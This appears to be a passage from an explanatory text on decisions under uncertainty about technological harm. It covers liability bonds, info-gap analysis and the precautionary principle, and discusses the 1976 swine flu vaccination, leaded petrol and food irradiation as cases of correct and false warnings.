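A reserve pays for damage after it happens. Slides on the European Environment Agency's "Late lessons" reports from CHE (2013), an American health and environment network, suggest wider use of liability bonds, which companies pay before they introduce a hazardous technology. If the coating contractor had to deposit £60 million, enough to cover two years of the known damage, and borrowed it at 5% while the deposit earned 3%, the bond would cost the contractor £1.2 million a year. If damage occurred, the city could collect the money even if the contractor had gone bankrupt. But nobody can work out the right deposit for a harm that nobody has imagined, and money can't restore people's health.

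### Info-gap analysis

Engineers often ask how wrong an estimate could be before a design fails. Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion turned this question into a decision method called info-gap analysis. Ben-Haim explains in *Managing innovation dilemmas* that the decision maker sets a required result, then chooses the option that achieves it over the widest range of errors in the estimates. The method uses no probabilities and does not assume a worst case.

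Suppose the city can choose between two coatings. The new one saves 10 a year with an estimated harm of 7.5, and an older one saves 4 with an estimated harm of 2. If the estimates are right, the new coating gains 2.5 a year and the older one gains 2. If the city only needs to avoid a loss, the older coating is more robust, because its harm can reach double the estimate, while the new coating's harm can be only 33% above it. If the city requires a gain of 2.25 a year, the older coating fails even if its estimate is right, while the new one passes as long as its harm is no more than 3% above the estimate.

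A decision analyst who commented on Ben-Haim's post objected that the method amounts to decision analysis without probabilities, and that experts can usually supply some. The analyst also thought it remarkably cautious to reject every plan that could bankrupt a firm, however small the chance. Ben-Haim replied that people should use probabilities when they know them, but that nobody knows the probability of a future invention. Decision makers can also choose how cautious to be, by accepting less robustness in return for a more ambitious target.

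Ben-Haim's reply answers the charge of excessive caution better than the criticism of the starting point. Info-gap analysis measures errors from the best estimate, which may be nearly worthless in the cases the method is meant for. Comparing 33% with 100% also assumes that errors of the same percentage are equally plausible for both coatings. If the new coating's estimate comes from years of trials and the older one's is a guess, a 100% error in the guess may be more likely than a 33% error in the measurement. To know which coating is safer, the city has to judge roughly how probable each error is.

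### The precautionary principle

Many governments have adopted the precautionary principle, a general rule for harms that are scientifically uncertain. In its weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a version of this. In its strong form, nobody may use a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe.

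Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, the city may not treat an unproven harm as zero, but it must still decide how much to spend on avoiding the harm. The strong form requires proof of safety, which no real test can provide. In the earlier example of repeated testing, the city did best to coat its pipes after three clean tests, even though the probability of harm was still 0.04. A city that waited for proof would test forever and never benefit from the coating.

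The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing carries risks too. The US response to swine flu in 1976 shows the difficulty. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, saying it was better to gamble on the side of caution. One government adviser, cautious about injecting 200 million people, proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer.

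The epidemic never came, but doctors vaccinated 40 million people. Officials stopped the programme after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Based on figures in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second "Late lessons" report, the programme and the lawsuits that followed cost about $225 million.

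The decision may still have been reasonable. An epidemic in 1968 had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented losses of that size, the planned $135 million was worth spending at any probability of an epidemic above about 3.5%. Storing the vaccine would have allowed the government to wait, but people might then have been vaccinated too late. In the 1957 epidemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the disease spread widely.

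Defenders of precaution can reply that Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to the weak form, which is true, but the weak form gives little guidance. They can also read the strong form as maximin, which does pick an option. Suppose, as before, that the bare pipes may already be doing £40 million of damage a year, which any lining would stop. Compared with harmless bare pipes, the city could lose £76 million by refusing the coating and at most £38 million by coating now, with waiting in between, so a city that follows maximin would coat at once. Maximin now favours the new technology because somebody has thought of a worse disaster for the old one, and it ignores how likely either disaster is.

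The most practical reply is to look for an option that reduces both risks. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, can form chemicals that cause cancer. A ban would have reduced the cancer risk but increased the risk of botulism. Instead, in 1978 the Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of monitoring starting, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens. However, regulators can't count on finding such an option.

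### A warning that was right

In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, told the Surgeon General that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, though he admitted that the company had no experimental data. By the end of 1924 at least 11 workers making the additive had died.

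*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) describes a conference that the Surgeon General called in May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Another doctor proposed the strong form of precaution, keeping the fuel off the market until somebody had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. Industry's supporters answered that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisoning.

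A committee of scientists then studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers for seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that wider use and longer exposure might reveal harm, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years manufacturers conducted and paid for all the research on the additive. Their leading scientist found lead even in the bodies of remote Mexican farmers and concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless.

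The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured the Earth's age. He kept finding lead contamination in rock samples and traced it to human activity. In 1965 he reported that people carried far more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, about 600 times as much according to Needleman and Gee. Four decades of use had produced little useful evidence because no independent researchers were looking for it.

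Between 1976 and 1980, nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. American health officials now act at 3.5 micrograms. Over the same years, lead in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of living Americans by about 824 million points in total, or roughly two and a half each.

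Needleman was a leading researcher on lead and children's intelligence, and the industry attacked him, so the chapter isn't a neutral account. But the record of what people knew in 1925 is clear enough to judge the decision without hindsight. The warnings were specific, the committee asked for more research, and engineers knew that blending alcohol into petrol also prevented knocking, although it cost more. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the general problem that a technology is easy to control early on, when people know little about its effects, but hard to control by the time they understand them.

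### A warning that was wrong

Irradiating food kills bacteria and insects. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed irradiated canned bacon in 1963 and withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no further foods for irradiation until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at doses up to 10 kilograys was safe to eat, and later reviews agreed.

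Hansen and Tickner think the withdrawal was completely reasonable given the evidence in 1968, but that regulators were too slow to change course afterwards. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year, with benefits 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs. The delay probably cost less than this, because many shoppers refused irradiated food even after regulators approved it, and cleaner processing can prevent some of the same illnesses.

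Leaded petrol did much more damage than the delay to irradiated food, but two cases can't show which kind of mistake is more common. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 regulations or scares that critics had called false alarms and confirmed only four: swine flu, irradiated food, the sweetener saccharin and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science on another third was still unsettled. They concluded that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

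Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Their definition also keeps the count of false alarms low, because it includes only cases where a regulator had acted and scientists were later at least 67% confident that there was no harm. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine led many British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it is excluded because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

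The unsettled cases are the larger problem. Banning a harmless technology also prevents the use that might have shown it to be harmless, so a false alarm can remain unsettled for decades. The four confirmed false alarms are therefore probably an undercount, and nobody knows by how much.
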